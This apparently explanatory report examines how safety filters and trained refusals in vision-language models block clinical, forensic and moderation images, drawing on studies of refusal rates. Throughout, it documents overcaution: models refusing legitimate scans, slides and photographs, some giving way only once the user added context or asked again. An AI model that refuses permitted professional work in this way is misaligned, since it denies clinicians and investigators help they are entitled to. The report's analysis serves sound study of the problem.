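# Harmful-image rules for vision models in clinical, forensic and moderation work

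## How a vision system comes to block an image

Companies that offer vision models set rules on which images the models may handle. The rules mostly concern nudity, sexual material, injury, weapons and abuse, and are meant to keep such material from the public and from people who would misuse it. But dermatologists, pathologists, forensic investigators and the moderators who remove abusive posts from social platforms work with such images. A rule based only on what an image shows blocks them along with everyone else.

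A worried adult might send a consumer chatbot a close-up photograph of a rash on someone's genitals and ask whether it looks serious. A useful reply names some common causes and explains when to see a doctor. A cautious provider may reasonably hold back further, since it cannot tell whose body is in the picture or how old that person is. In a dermatology service, the same photograph is a routine referral. The clinician wants a close description of the lesions and a list of possible diagnoses, so a model that declines has failed at the job. In a moderation queue, where a platform collects posts that its users have reported, the moderator needs a label rather than a diagnosis: exposed genitals, apparently a medical photo, no sexual activity. The platform may well remove the post afterwards, but the model has to process the picture to produce that label.

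The photograph is the same in all three places, but the deployment context differs, meaning who uses the model, for what task, on which images, and where the output goes.

### What the model receives

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, and some models also make or edit images. A current example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Roboflow, a company that benchmarks vision models, lists it as accepting text and images and producing text. In a typical design, an encoder divides the image into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. The language model then processes those numbers in one sequence with the words of the question.

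A picture in that sequence can be identified as clinical only from the accompanying words or from a clue in the picture itself, such as a ruler or a surgical drape. Much of the context therefore has to come from the operator, the organisation that builds a service on a provider's model and sets its instructions. For example, the operator might be a firm that sells image-reading software to hospitals, and the provider might be OpenAI. Either may write a policy, the rule that lists which images a service allows.

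### Five places where an image can stop

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, dated April, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), dated September, both describe the layers of a working system. A system card is the document a developer issues with a model to set out its safeguards and tests. Both cards cover models that make and edit pictures, so the last layer inspects the finished picture, whereas a dermatology assistant's last layer would inspect text. The other layers also make sense for a model that only reads images.

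The earliest restriction is filtering the training data, which happens before anyone uploads an image. For the Images 2.5 models, OpenAI ran safety classifiers over the training data to prevent or reduce the use of harmful or sensitive content, including sexual content involving minors. Users of a model filtered this way get an answer rather than a visible block, but the answer may be poor if few relevant images were left in the training data. Giving users permission later does not restore the missing images.

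Uploads may also be blocked by a filter, a separate classifier that stops an image before the model sees it or an answer before the user sees it. OpenAI's filter is a multimodal model, which the company calls a safety reasoning model. It checks all the text and every image going into the image tool, and generation stops if it finds that any input violates policy. A guardrail model is a model whose only task is to judge whether content breaks a policy. In April OpenAI described its guardrail model as trained to reason about content policies. The September description adds that the model considers the intent of the prompt and analyzes the image and prompt together, which is meant to catch malicious edits. This addition could help with the rash photograph, because the words sent with it may be the only sign of a medical purpose.

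Even when an image passes the filter, the model can still refuse the request. A refusal is the model's own decision, learned in training, not to do what the user asks. OpenAI (2025) described the chat model's refusals as the first line of defence for image generation in GPT-4o. In the 2026 cards, however, "upstream refusals" come from separate checks that run before a request reaches the image model, so in the terms used here they are filters. The distinction matters to operators because they may be able to adjust or replace a filter but can influence a refusal only through instructions.

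Refusals also come in a softer form. The thinking mode of Images 2.0 transforms a forbidden request into a safe one, a behaviour OpenAI calls safe completion. In OpenAI's April test it produced forbidden images in 6.7% of attempts, against 22.0% for the standard mode. A similar habit in a model that reads images could give a dermatologist a vague paragraph and the advice to consult a doctor, with no error message to show that anything was held back. (How often models refuse medical images outright is a matter for the next section.)

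In both cards, the output filter uses the safety reasoning model to check the finished picture before the user sees it. For text, OpenAI's current developer guide describes an option in which the model generates its answer normally, and the operator receives it with moderation scores and decides what to do with them. The guide warns that a refusal or other careful response can still trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. An accurate description of a stab wound seems to run the same risk.

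The last layer is action against the account. OpenAI suspends accounts in some cases where it detects continuing misuse related to biological weapons. For child sexual abuse material (CSAM), OpenAI's *combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* says the company reports every instance to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, and immediately bans the associated accounts. In November 2026 it added an intermediate step for people who try to find abusive material in ChatGPT. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that ChatGPT shows a warning, removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours, with longer restrictions or closure for repeated violations. A clinician whose account is closed by mistake loses the tool for every later patient, not just for one picture.

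### What several layers do together

Every filter can mistakenly stop a legitimate image or request (a false block) or let a forbidden one through (a false pass).

In OpenAI's April test, checking both prompts and images caught more violations than either check alone. The company ran 3,112 prompts written to elicit forbidden images, and its automated grader, taking the consensus of ten judgements, marked 685 of the resulting images as violations. The image check caught 598 of these, and the prompt check caught 529, including 60 that the image check had missed. Together they caught 658, or 96.1%, and missed 27. In thinking mode, the two checks caught a smaller share, 87.5% of 464 violations, perhaps because violations that get past the model's own safeguards are harder to recognise.

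An image gets through such a system only if every layer passes it, so adding a layer can only reduce false passes and increase false blocks. Every prompt in the April and September tests aimed at a forbidden image, so OpenAI's published results measure false passes but not how often the same layers block legitimate work. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that 4 billion images are created a week. At that volume, a false-block rate of one in a thousand, assumed here only to show the scale, would mean about 4 million wrongly blocked images a week.

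The September results also differ by subject. On prompts aimed at sexual images, the larger of the two Images 2.5 models gave a safe picture 10.4% of the time, and the moderation layers blocked 89.1%. For violence and gore, the figures were 83.1% and 16.3%. Fewer than 1% of prompts in either group ended with a forbidden image on the screen. Blocking therefore provides nearly all the protection against sexual content, and if it is too cautious, it would probably affect legitimate pictures of bodies first.

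OpenAI's programming interface lets developers set the moderation level for generated images to "auto", the default, or "low", which is less restrictive. The setting controls only overall strictness, so developers can't use it to allow genitals in their service while blocking gore.

### Triggers, exemptions and scores

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides a rule into triggers and exemptions. A trigger is a visible fact, such as exposed genitalia or a firearm, that can cause a rule to block an image. An exemption is a fact, such as a medical setting, that can cancel a trigger under some policies. In the paper's catalogue, the rash photograph could have two triggers, exposed genitals and a severe skin condition. The paper's social-media rule blocks an image with either trigger, while its medical rule allows both if the image counts as medical or educational (a section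 below covers rules that vary in this way).

That last condition is narrower than it sounds. The catalogue defines medical or educational material as a medical illustration, an anatomical chart, a pathological diagram or health education material. A patient's phone snapshot doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, so an annotator who follows the definition strictly could deny the exemption to an ordinary clinical photograph.

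Commercial filters often include triggers and exemptions in the definitions of broad categories. OpenAI's general moderation model, omni-moderation, is free for developers and accepts text and images. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists thirteen categories, six of which work on images: three for self-harm, one for sexual content and two for violence. The sexual category covers content meant to arouse and excludes sex education and wellness, so the rash photograph should pass under the written definition. Violence has no such exclusion and covers anything that depicts "death, violence, or physical injury", which can include a burn, an operation scar or a post-mortem photograph. No image category specifically names weapons. Sexual content involving minors is a text-only category, and OpenAI directs approved organisations to a separate classifier for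 images of that kind.

For each category, the model returns a score between 0 and 1, which is higher the more confident it is that the content belongs there. The system treats an image as forbidden when a score reaches a threshold that someone has chosen, and these thresholds vary widely. To compare older detectors, *SafeVision* (2025) set the threshold at 0.8 for one that finds sexual and other unsuitable images, 0.5 for one that finds nudity and 0.9 for one that finds weapons. In the post *Understanding category_scores moderation values* on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes an image that the moderation model flagged for violence at a score of about 0.35. The developer wanted to publish harmless pictures that might include a weapon, a skull or some revealing clothing, and asked whether to add logic to avoid the false alarms.

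OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic decision to block. Its example is a single frame from a war film, which scores above 0.8 for violence. The score is correct, but it does not determine whether a film archive should block the frame. A false block in specialist work will often happen because the rule is wrong for the setting, even though the detector has recognised the content accurately.

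The detector's accuracy on images is only partly documented. OpenAI's information for developers gives accuracy figures only for text. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) provides one outside check, using 400 AI-generated images that two people labeled safe or unsafe, settling disagreements by discussion. OpenAI's moderation model agreed with the final labels on 89.2% of the images, compared with 73.5% and 59.0% for two other checkers. That is a respectable result, but it may not hold for clinical photographs, and an overall agreement rate doesn't separate false blocks from false passes.

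### Why the same filter behaves differently in a clinic

The share of flags that are correct depends on both the quality of the filter and the base rate, the proportion of incoming images that are forbidden. In an example with invented numbers, a filter catches 95% of forbidden images wherever it runs. On a public service, 1% of uploads are forbidden, and the filter flags 2% of the legitimate ones. In a clinic, 1 image in 10,000 is forbidden, and the filter flags 40% of the legitimate ones because so many show bare skin or open wounds.

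| Invented figures, per million uploads | Public service | Clinic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Forbidden images | 10,000 | 100 |
| Forbidden images flagged | 9,500 | 95 |
| Legitimate images | 990,000 | 999,900 |
| Legitimate images flagged | 19,800 | 399,960 |
| All flags | 29,300 | 400,055 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 32% | about 0.02% |

The proportion of correct flags is *cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *b* is the base rate, *c* is the share of forbidden images caught and *f* is the share of legitimate images flagged. A human reviewer would look at about three flagged images for each forbidden one on the public service, and about 4,200 in the clinic.

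The share of correct flags is lower at the clinic for two reasons. Forbidden images are so rare there that even if the filter flagged only 2% of legitimate images, as it does elsewhere, only about 0.5% of its flags would be correct. It actually flags 40% of the clinic's legitimate images, which cuts that share by a further factor of twenty. To match the public service's 32% share of correct flags with the same catch rate, the clinic would need a filter that flags about 1 legitimate image in 5,000.

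Figures from real services vary too. In November 2026, OpenAI released a new CSAM classifier, which it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Newsroom America reports that the company estimated the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, which would make each flag about twice as likely to be correct. Among early partners, reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM, while at invideo AI one flagged case in four led to a ban. These two figures measure different outcomes, so base rates alone can't explain the gap between them, and a hospital couldn't safely assume that either would apply to its own images.

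Calibrating the scores doesn't remove the problem. OpenAI wrote in *Upgrading the moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) that it had calibrated the scores to reflect the likelihood that content matches a category. Such calibration holds for a particular mix of images. A score of 0.6 that means a 60% chance on general web traffic may not mean 60% on a hospital ward, where nearly every image is medical. OpenAI also warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibrating over time, because it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model.

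The two kinds of error can also differ in how much harm they do. If the score does give the true chance that an image is forbidden, it makes sense to block the image when that chance, multiplied by the harm of a false pass, exceeds the chance that the image is legitimate, multiplied by the harm of a false block. The operator of a public chatbot who considers a false pass 19 times as harmful as a false block would therefore block images with more than a 5% chance of being forbidden, while a clinic that considers the two equally harmful would block only those above 50%.

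A clinic and a public chatbot therefore need different thresholds, and adjusting the threshold may still not be enough for the clinic. Clinical photographs score high for nudity because they show nudity, so a hospital that raises the threshold until its own photographs pass has more or less switched the nudity filter off. That may be sensible on a ward but would be reckless on a public chatbot.

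## Blocked images in radiology, pathology, dermatology and urology

Vision models usually refuse clinical images for one of two reasons. The image may resemble something the provider forbids, such as nudity or gore, so a filter blocks it or the model declines to continue. Or the image may be acceptable, but the question asks for a diagnosis, which the model was trained to leave to doctors. Medical studies often combine both in one count of refusals, sometimes along with answers missing because of technical problems, such as a server error.

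A new threshold or a medical exemption can help when a nudity filter blocks an image, but if the model refuses because it was trained to avoid medical advice, the hospital has to tell it who is asking and why, or use a model trained differently.

An experiment could separate the two causes by crossing two kinds of photograph with two kinds of question:

| | Rash on a forearm | Rash on the genitals |
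|---|---|---|
| "What colour and shape are the marks?" | Neither cause applies | Declined if the picture looks forbidden |
| "Which disease is this?" | Declined if the model avoids medical advice | Either cause could apply |

None of the clinical studies below used this design, so their evidence is indirect. It comes from how the model words its refusals, which images it refuses, and whether it complies when the user adds the patient's history or repeats the request.

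*Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), a study from outside medicine, tested how well models predict the emotions that photographs arouse in viewers. The task involves no medical advice, so only the images can explain the blocking. GPT-4.1 blocked only erotic scenes, nudity and exposed intimate body parts. Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked those and much else, including corpses, accident victims, exposed entrails, severe cuts to the face and body, and predators eating their prey. A filter like Gemini's could hinder a trauma surgeon or a wound clinic. However, the photographs came from emotion research collections that include extreme material, and a less graphic picture of a surgical wound might well pass.

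### Refusals to interpret slides and scans

The clearest evidence of advice avoidance comes from pathology. A pathologist's image usually shows a thin slice of tissue under a microscope, dyed pink and purple, and looks nothing like nudity or an injury. In *A multimodal generative AI copilot for human pathology*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4V in February 2024 on 52 such images, each with a multiple-choice question about the diagnosis. GPT-4V answered 28 when given only the image and question, and 47 when the researchers added a short clinical summary with details such as the patient's age, sex, symptoms and scan findings. They retried each refused question up to twice, so the first-attempt refusal rate was at least as high as these figures imply.

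The images were identical in both rounds, so their appearance alone can't explain the 19 extra answers. The wording of the refusals also suggests that appearance wasn't the only cause. GPT-4V told users it could not interpret the pathology image and that they should consult a medical professional. It also refused 38 of 260 open questions about the same cases, a set that included general questions about treatment and further tests.

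Lu and colleagues counted every refusal as a wrong answer, so GPT-4V scored 25% without clinical context (13 of 52 questions). It answered 28 of those questions, and its accuracy on them was 46%. With context, the two figures were 63.5% and about 70%. Refusals therefore account for much of the model's apparent weakness, but not all of it. The same team's specialist model, PathChat, was still 32 percentage points ahead on the 28 questions that GPT-4V answered without context. A pathology department choosing between the two models would want both figures, because the lower one measures the accuracy it would get in practice and the higher one roughly estimates what GPT-4V could do if it stopped refusing.

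Radiologists at a German university hospital had similar results. In *Revolution or risk?*, Huppertz, Siepmann and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V on 206 X-ray, CT, MRI and angiography images through the ChatGPT website between October 2023 and January 2024. When they asked only for the most likely diagnosis, it refused 89 times (43%). When they also gave the patient's age, sex and main complaint, it refused 27 times (13%). No type of scan stood out, and refusal rates ranged from 23% for MRI to 35% for plain X-rays.

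GPT-4V's stated reason for refusing was that it was not a medical professional. The researchers then asked it to please answer the question and, if that failed, told it that the question served an educational purpose. They eventually got a diagnosis for every image this way. A filter that had rejected the file would be very unlikely to accept it after a second request, so the refusals almost certainly came from the model's training to avoid giving medical advice.

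Clinical context may reduce refusals in two ways, which neither study separates. It suggests that a professional is asking, and it makes the question easier, which gives a model less reason to refuse. The radiology results show how much GPT-4V relied on the text. In 47 cases it corrected a wrong diagnosis after receiving the context. When the researchers kept the text but substituted a normal scan, GPT-4V recognised the scan as normal in only 4 of the 47. Across all 412 responses, it fabricated 258 findings. A refusal in 2023 often withheld an answer that the radiologist was better off without, but refusals presumably do more harm now that models have improved.

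Other radiology results are harder to interpret because of how the researchers handled missing answers. In *Assessing GPT-4 multimodal performance in radiological image analysis*, Brin, Sorin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V 230 emergency-room images and asked for the type of scan, the body region and the diagnosis. They excluded 9, 13 and 14 images from the respective analyses because GPT-4V gave no answer. In some of these cases it replied that it was unable to interpret medical images, which is a refusal. In others it wrote only "unknown", which may have been an honest admission that it didn't know. The published totals don't separate the two. The researchers also told the model in the prompt that the images were part of a study, which may have reduced refusals.

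Eight of the 14 missing diagnoses were for ultrasound images, and five of those eight seem to have been testicular scans. The collection held 18 testicular scans, and the reported accuracy of 7.7% fits one correct diagnosis out of 13. By the same arithmetic, only 3 of the 46 kidney ultrasounds lacked a diagnosis. Difficulty in reading the scans explains this gap at least as well as a filter for genital images, which could also produce it. GPT-4V identified the anatomy correctly in just 1 of 15 testicular scans, and a model that can't recognize a testicle is unlikely to refuse a scan because it shows one.

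In *Evaluating Bard Gemini Pro and GPT-4 Vision Against Student Performance*, Roos, Martin and Kaczmarczyk (2024) gave 1,070 illustrated medical exam questions to GPT-4V and Google's Bard Gemini Pro. Google's system also rated the questions for sexual content, hate speech, harassment and dangerous content. Almost every rating was "negligible", the lowest level, and only one question received a higher rating for sexual content. Yet GPT-4V left 172 questions unanswered (16%), and Bard left 44.

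The ratings can't show whether forbidden content caused the missing answers. They cover only the 1,026 questions that Bard answered. The other 44 ended in an internal server error and received no rating, and the 172 missing answers came from another company's model, which has its own rules. The ratings do suggest that Google's classifier rarely mistook exam material for pornography.

GPT-4V left 27% of the German questions unanswered, compared with 8% of the English ones. The two sets contained different questions, so language may not be the reason, but nothing in the study suggests that the German pictures were more explicit.

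### The urology test of four chatbots

By 2025, the big differences in refusals were between products. In *An Exploratory Study* (October 2026), Yudovich, Mainer and colleagues tested four chatbots in May 2025 on 16 urological images, four each from X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI. They used the public websites and asked each chatbot to identify the type of image and describe the findings. ChatGPT-4o and Grok 2 answered all 16, Gemini 1.5 declined all 16, and Microsoft's Copilot declined four.

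Gemini refused every scan, from a kidney stone on a plain X-ray to a suspected prostate cancer on MRI, and every refusal was a content-policy message. The scans showed kidneys, bladders and nearby organs, and few people would find them indecent or gory. The refusals look more like the result of a general rule against interpreting medical images than a reaction to particular pictures.

Copilot declined four of the 16 images: ultrasounds of a kidney stone, a swollen kidney and a normal bladder, and an MRI of a kidney mass. It described the one ultrasound of a scrotum, though badly, so genital anatomy itself was not the trigger. The researchers then resubmitted every image with a red arrow pointing to the abnormality and a narrower question. Copilot declined the same four and answered the rest. If it had picked four at random the second time, the chance of picking the same four would have been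 1 in 1,820. A rule against medical advice would have applied equally to all 16, so some feature of those four images probably set off a filter. Microsoft does not publish enough about its moderation for outsiders to identify that feature.

The test was small, and four refusals out of 16 are compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 50%. The researchers made one attempt per image and prompt, and did not record the exact version of each model or the account tier. They also supplied no clinical history, so they can't say whether a line of context would have changed Gemini's behaviour, as it changed GPT-4V's. The results come from consumer websites in May 2025, and a hospital using the same models through a paid API may encounter different filters.

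The study shows how leaving out refusals can make a product look better than it is. On the 12 images that ChatGPT, Grok and Copilot all answered, the researchers found no detectable difference between the three once the arrows were in place. When they included all 16 images and gave each refusal the lowest score, ChatGPT scored higher than Copilot by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. Yudovich and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates separately from accuracy, which seems right, since a clinician whose scan is declined has no answer to check.

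### Why fewer disclaimers do not mean fewer blocks

Models now warn users much less often that they are not doctors, which might suggest that refusals are disappearing too. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested several generations of models in early 2025 on 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin photographs. They submitted each image three times, with questions a patient might ask ("What does my mammogram mean?"). The reported share of image answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% for models released in 2023 to 1.05% for those released in 2025. In a parallel test with 500 written questions, the share fell from 26.3% for a 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models.

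The rates for individual models give a less tidy picture:

| Share of image answers with a disclaimer | Mammograms | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | 34% | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| Grok Beta (2023) | 22.2% | 22.2% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 0% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 26.9% | 68.8% | 26.0% |

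The plain average disclaimer rate for the four 2025 models is about 10%, roughly ten times the published 1.05%. Without Google's Gemini, it is about 0.3%. The other three companies' models had almost stopped adding disclaimers, while Google's still added them often.

Disclaimers seem to have depended more on medical risk than on nudity. All 500 mammograms show breasts, but GPT-4 Turbo's disclaimer rate rose with the suspicion of cancer, reaching 52% for the most suspicious group. This pattern resembles the caution behind refusals to give medical advice, and the decline in disclaimers may mean that developers have relaxed that caution.

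Sharma and colleagues did not measure blocks. They searched the answers for statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". If an upload filter stops an image, there is no answer to search, so a provider could double its blocks while its disclaimer rate kept falling. A refusal that begins "I am an AI" could count as a disclaimer, in which case part of the decline would reflect refusals turning into answers. Readers can't tell from the published rates how large that part is. Their definition of a disclaimer also leaves out advice to consult a doctor, so a vague reply that sends the patient elsewhere would count as free of disclaimers.

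Disclaimer rates are also hard to compare between studies. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of low back pain, found disclaimers in 82.8% of 250 text answers but only 28% of 50 image answers. ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 added none to their image answers. The rate for text answers is unlikely to have risen from 1% to 83% within a generation of models, so the two teams probably counted different things or asked very different questions. Neither team found disclaimers in image answers from the newest ChatGPT and Grok models it tested.

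### Genital, breast and child skin images

Dermatologists photograph the body parts that nudity filters are designed to detect, so dermatology seems the most likely specialty for the image itself to cause a block. It also has the least evidence, and no published study appears to report how often general vision models, or the upload filters in front of them, block clinical photographs of genitals, breasts or children's skin.

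*Clinical Features and Follow-Up of the First Two Cases of Mpox* describes a 53-year-old man in Trinidad and Tobago who sent his clinic a WhatsApp photo of a painless lesion on his penis in July 2023. The clinic suspected mpox and called him in for swabs, but his general practitioner doubted that anyone could diagnose mpox from one painless genital ulcer. A second opinion would have been useful, but a vision model with a strict nudity filter could not have given one.

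*Special Challenges of Sensitive Images*, a white paper on how hospitals should handle such material, gives photographs from before and after a mastectomy as an example and says hospitals may reasonably treat mammograms, pelvic X-rays and CT scans as sensitive too. The white paper is about hospital archives, but a hospital that used its labels to decide what to send to an outside model would hold back a lot of routine radiology. The researchers in the disclaimer study used 500 mammograms but did not count refusals, so their results don't show whether filters react to X-rays of breasts.

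Gaps in public datasets make the problem harder to study. *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads* (2024) introduced SCIN, a collection of skin photographs from people who responded to search advertisements. SCIN is broader than most earlier collections, which concentrate on skin cancer, and includes many rashes and infections. But its age groups start at 18 and add up to 100%, so it includes no children. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) used SCIN's 5,033 cases to compare general models with dermatologists, so its results don't show how well the models assess rashes in children.

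A test can lack genital images because its source does not include them. *Capability of GPT-4V(ision) in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination* had to leave out two questions from the February 2023 exam because the health ministry's website, which carries the other questions and answers, did not include their images of female genitals. Leaving out two questions hardly affects the overall score, but it meant the study could not show how GPT-4V handled such images.

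Some specialist collections include images of the genital and anal area. *Using deep learning systems for diagnosing common skin lesions in sexual health* used photographs of 33 common conditions there, which clinicians at the Melbourne Sexual Health Centre had taken since 2010 with patients' written consent for research. *Radiomics analysis for the early diagnosis of common sexually transmitted infections* used another collection, the STI Atlas. Of its 145 cases of lichen sclerosus, a chronic skin disease, 127 were genital. If a general dataset with the same cases excluded genital images, it would keep only 18 of them, about 12%, but still list the disease among those it covers.

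*Use of AI in Identification of Sexually Transmitted Infections and Anogenital Dermatoses*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of the research concerned mpox, while syphilis had received little attention. AI systems did well on mpox, herpes, genital warts, psoriasis and scabies, but the review rated the risk of bias as high and found a lack of clinical validation. No published experiment appears to compare the same model trained with and without genital images, so it is unknown how much accuracy a general model loses when its training data contain few of them.

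There is slightly more evidence on images of children. Lahut, Erdede and Sezer Yamanel (2026), in *Comparative Expert Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models for Pediatric Rash Diagnosis*, found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok gave mostly acceptable answers about childhood rashes, although each missed the diagnosis in at least one difficult case. These models therefore accept childhood rashes as a subject. A photograph of a child's genitals is far more likely to be blocked, whether a clinic or a worried parent submits it. The parent's case is discussed later, with the limits on images of children.

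### Refusal rates of models released in 2026

Few tests of recent models count refusals. One exception, *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, sent each of 705 panoramic dental X-rays to three models under 12 prompt conditions that varied the patient's stated race and sex. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a recommendation every time. GPT-5.4 returned "unable to determine" for 227 of 8,460 requests, or 2.7%.

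The paper calls these 227 answers content-policy refusals but also suggests that ambiguous images caused them. A model that declines because it can't read an X-ray isn't enforcing a content policy. Each X-ray was submitted 12 times, so 19 difficult images could account for all 227 answers. Even if all were true refusals, the rate would be far below GPT-4V's 43% on hospital scans in 2023. The images and prompts differ too much for a precise comparison, but general refusals to interpret scans do seem to have become uncommon, at least in these models.

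Models also accept clinical photographs outside the usual nudity categories. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each assessed all 200 cases of mouth disease from a photograph and the patient's clinical details. Those details may have helped, as clinical details did with GPT-4V.

Researchers often write prompts that make refusal less likely, which is sensible for measuring accuracy. *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude in clinical and dermoscopic image analysis* asked for the most likely diagnosis of a skin lesion and added "It is just for research". Roos and colleagues told their models to act as an expert physician. A doctor who types a plain question into a chatbot may get more refusals than these studies suggest.

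Some images may be excluded even earlier, while researchers are building the test. *ReXInTheWild* (Banerjee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 484 medical photographs and reported accuracies of 78% for Gemini 3, 72% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 68% for GPT-5, but reported no separate count of refusals. GPT-5 had screened the candidate photographs and drafted the questions, so any picture it refused to handle would probably have been dropped before the other models saw it. The team also told GPT-5 to skip pictures mainly about skin disease, since other datasets cover those.

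The medical model MedGemma scored 37% on the same benchmark, again with no report of whether any of the lost marks were refusals. Specialist training can also change which images a model refuses. Lu and colleagues trained PathChat to refuse images unrelated to pathology, such as holiday photos. No refusal rates seem to be available for medical models released in 2026 or for image-reading products sold to clinicians.

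Newer safeguards that don't target nudity or medical advice can also divert medical questions. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass them to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 ordinary health questions, all text, and found that 48.6% were rerouted, including 79.3% of reproductive and obstetric questions and 88.9% of cancer questions. Disease vocabulary seems to have mattered more than whether a question sought medical advice, since the safeguard rerouted 27 of the 30 questions containing the word "cancer" but only 1 of the 55 about diagnosis and treatment.

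Rerouting is milder than refusal because Opus 4.8 may have answered well, though Adiniaev and colleagues did not record whether it did. In a further 21 cases, a safety interruption cut Fable 5 off partway through its answer. Anthropic later said it had set a wider safety margin than at any earlier launch, knowing that this would block more harmless requests. A pathologist's question about a tumour slide is likely to contain the same disease vocabulary, but nobody appears to have published a test of how the safeguard treats questions that come with a medical image.

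## Injury, weapon and abuse images in forensic work and content moderation

Forensic work and content moderation often involve examining images that a provider forbids, whereas a clinical photograph may only resemble forbidden content.

A forensic pathologist may need to classify a wound, for instance as a bullet entry or exit wound, or to read a CT scan made after death. A crime-scene investigator describes a room and notes what might be evidence. A digital examiner searches the thousands of pictures on a seized phone for a gun, a bag or a face. A moderator judges whether a post that users have reported breaks the platform's rules. A filter that blocked every picture of injury, weapons or nudity would keep the digital examiner from seeing the pictures most likely to be evidence.

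Researchers have tried AI models on all these tasks, but they mostly measured accuracy and did not report how often the models refused. The most useful figures on refusals come from a psychology experiment that used film scenes.

### Gunshot wounds

The older approach is to train a small model for a single task. In *Artificial intelligence for human gunshot wound classification*, Cheng, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) cropped 2,028 entrance wounds and 1,314 exit wounds from 2,418 photographs in their institution's forensic archive. Their model correctly classified 88% of 708 further wounds not used in training, with almost the same accuracy for entrances and exits.

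The team then showed the 100 wounds on which the model had done worst to two experienced forensic pathologists, who got 56 right against the model's 15. This comparison is biased against the model because the wounds were chosen for its errors. But on the 46 exit wounds in the group, the pathologists did hardly better than the model, getting 13 right against its 10, so some exit wounds are hard to recognise from a photograph.

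This classifier has no content policy, no training in what to decline, and no way to refuse an image. It calculates the probability that a wound is an entrance wound and labels anything below 50% an exit wound. It would also label a photograph with no wound in it as one or the other, and it can't describe the soot around a wound or explain its answer, which is why forensic departments are interested in general models.

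Sessa, Guardo and colleagues (2025), in *From Description to Diagnostics*, tested such a model, ChatGPT-4, in five phases. In the first, they uploaded 36 photographs of gunshot wounds from a medical website, 28 of entrances and 8 of exits, and asked for a description of each "from a medico-legal point of view". They graded each description as correct, partially correct or incorrect. In the second phase, they told ChatGPT in the same chat what it had got wrong and showed it the same photographs again. They call this machine-learning training, although they explain that it did not retrain the model. In the third and fourth phases, they repeated the procedure with 40 photographs of uninjured skin. In the fifth, they had ChatGPT describe 40 photographs from 16 suicides and homicides.

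After the feedback, ChatGPT correctly identified 68% of entrance wounds, up 18 percentage points, and 38% of exit wounds, down 13 points. With so few pictures, that amounts to five more entrance wounds and one fewer exit wound. The abstract calls the gain on entrance wounds statistically significant, but the results section reports no significant difference (p > 0.05). The apparent gain also came on pictures for which the researchers had already corrected ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT did better on uninjured skin, with 88% correct before feedback and 95% after. In the real cases, it recognised entrance wounds significantly more often than exit wounds.

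The results include no count of refusals, and none of the three grades was for refusals. If ChatGPT declined a picture, the researchers must have marked the answer wrong, asked again or dropped the picture. Refusals were also less likely because the question indicated a professional purpose and the team cropped each photograph to the wound, which protected the victims' privacy but also removed faces, naked bodies and much of the blood. A pathologist who uploads a full set of autopsy photographs might get a different response.

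Researchers are still developing specialist models. *DRDarkNet*, for example, classifies injuries in autopsy photographs and describes an earlier model, trained on 394 images, for forensic examinations after sexual assault. A general service is probably least likely to accept images from such examinations, so a department that wants help with them may have to train its own model.

### Scans, crime scenes and exam questions

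Post-mortem CT scans should trigger image filters less often, since a grey cross-section shows no bare skin or blood, but the evidence so far doesn't confirm this. In *Diagnostic Performance of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus*, Ishida, Gonoi and colleagues (2024) gave the two models the medical histories and scan findings of 100 hospital patients and asked for the causes of death. GPT-4o's first answer for the underlying cause was right in 78% of cases and Claude's in 75%. But radiologists had read the scans and written up the findings, so the models received only text and there was no image for a filter to block. All the deaths were also natural, so the records contained no shootings or stabbings that might have triggered a text filter.

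Shen, Shen and colleagues wrote prompts for giving the scan images themselves to a vision-language model. Their prompt tells the model that it is an expert forensic radiologist and states the known cause of death. That makes sense for writing descriptions to accompany a set of images, but an examiner who doesn't yet know the cause of death would have to give the model less context. In the radiology tests, GPT-4V refused more often when the question came without context.

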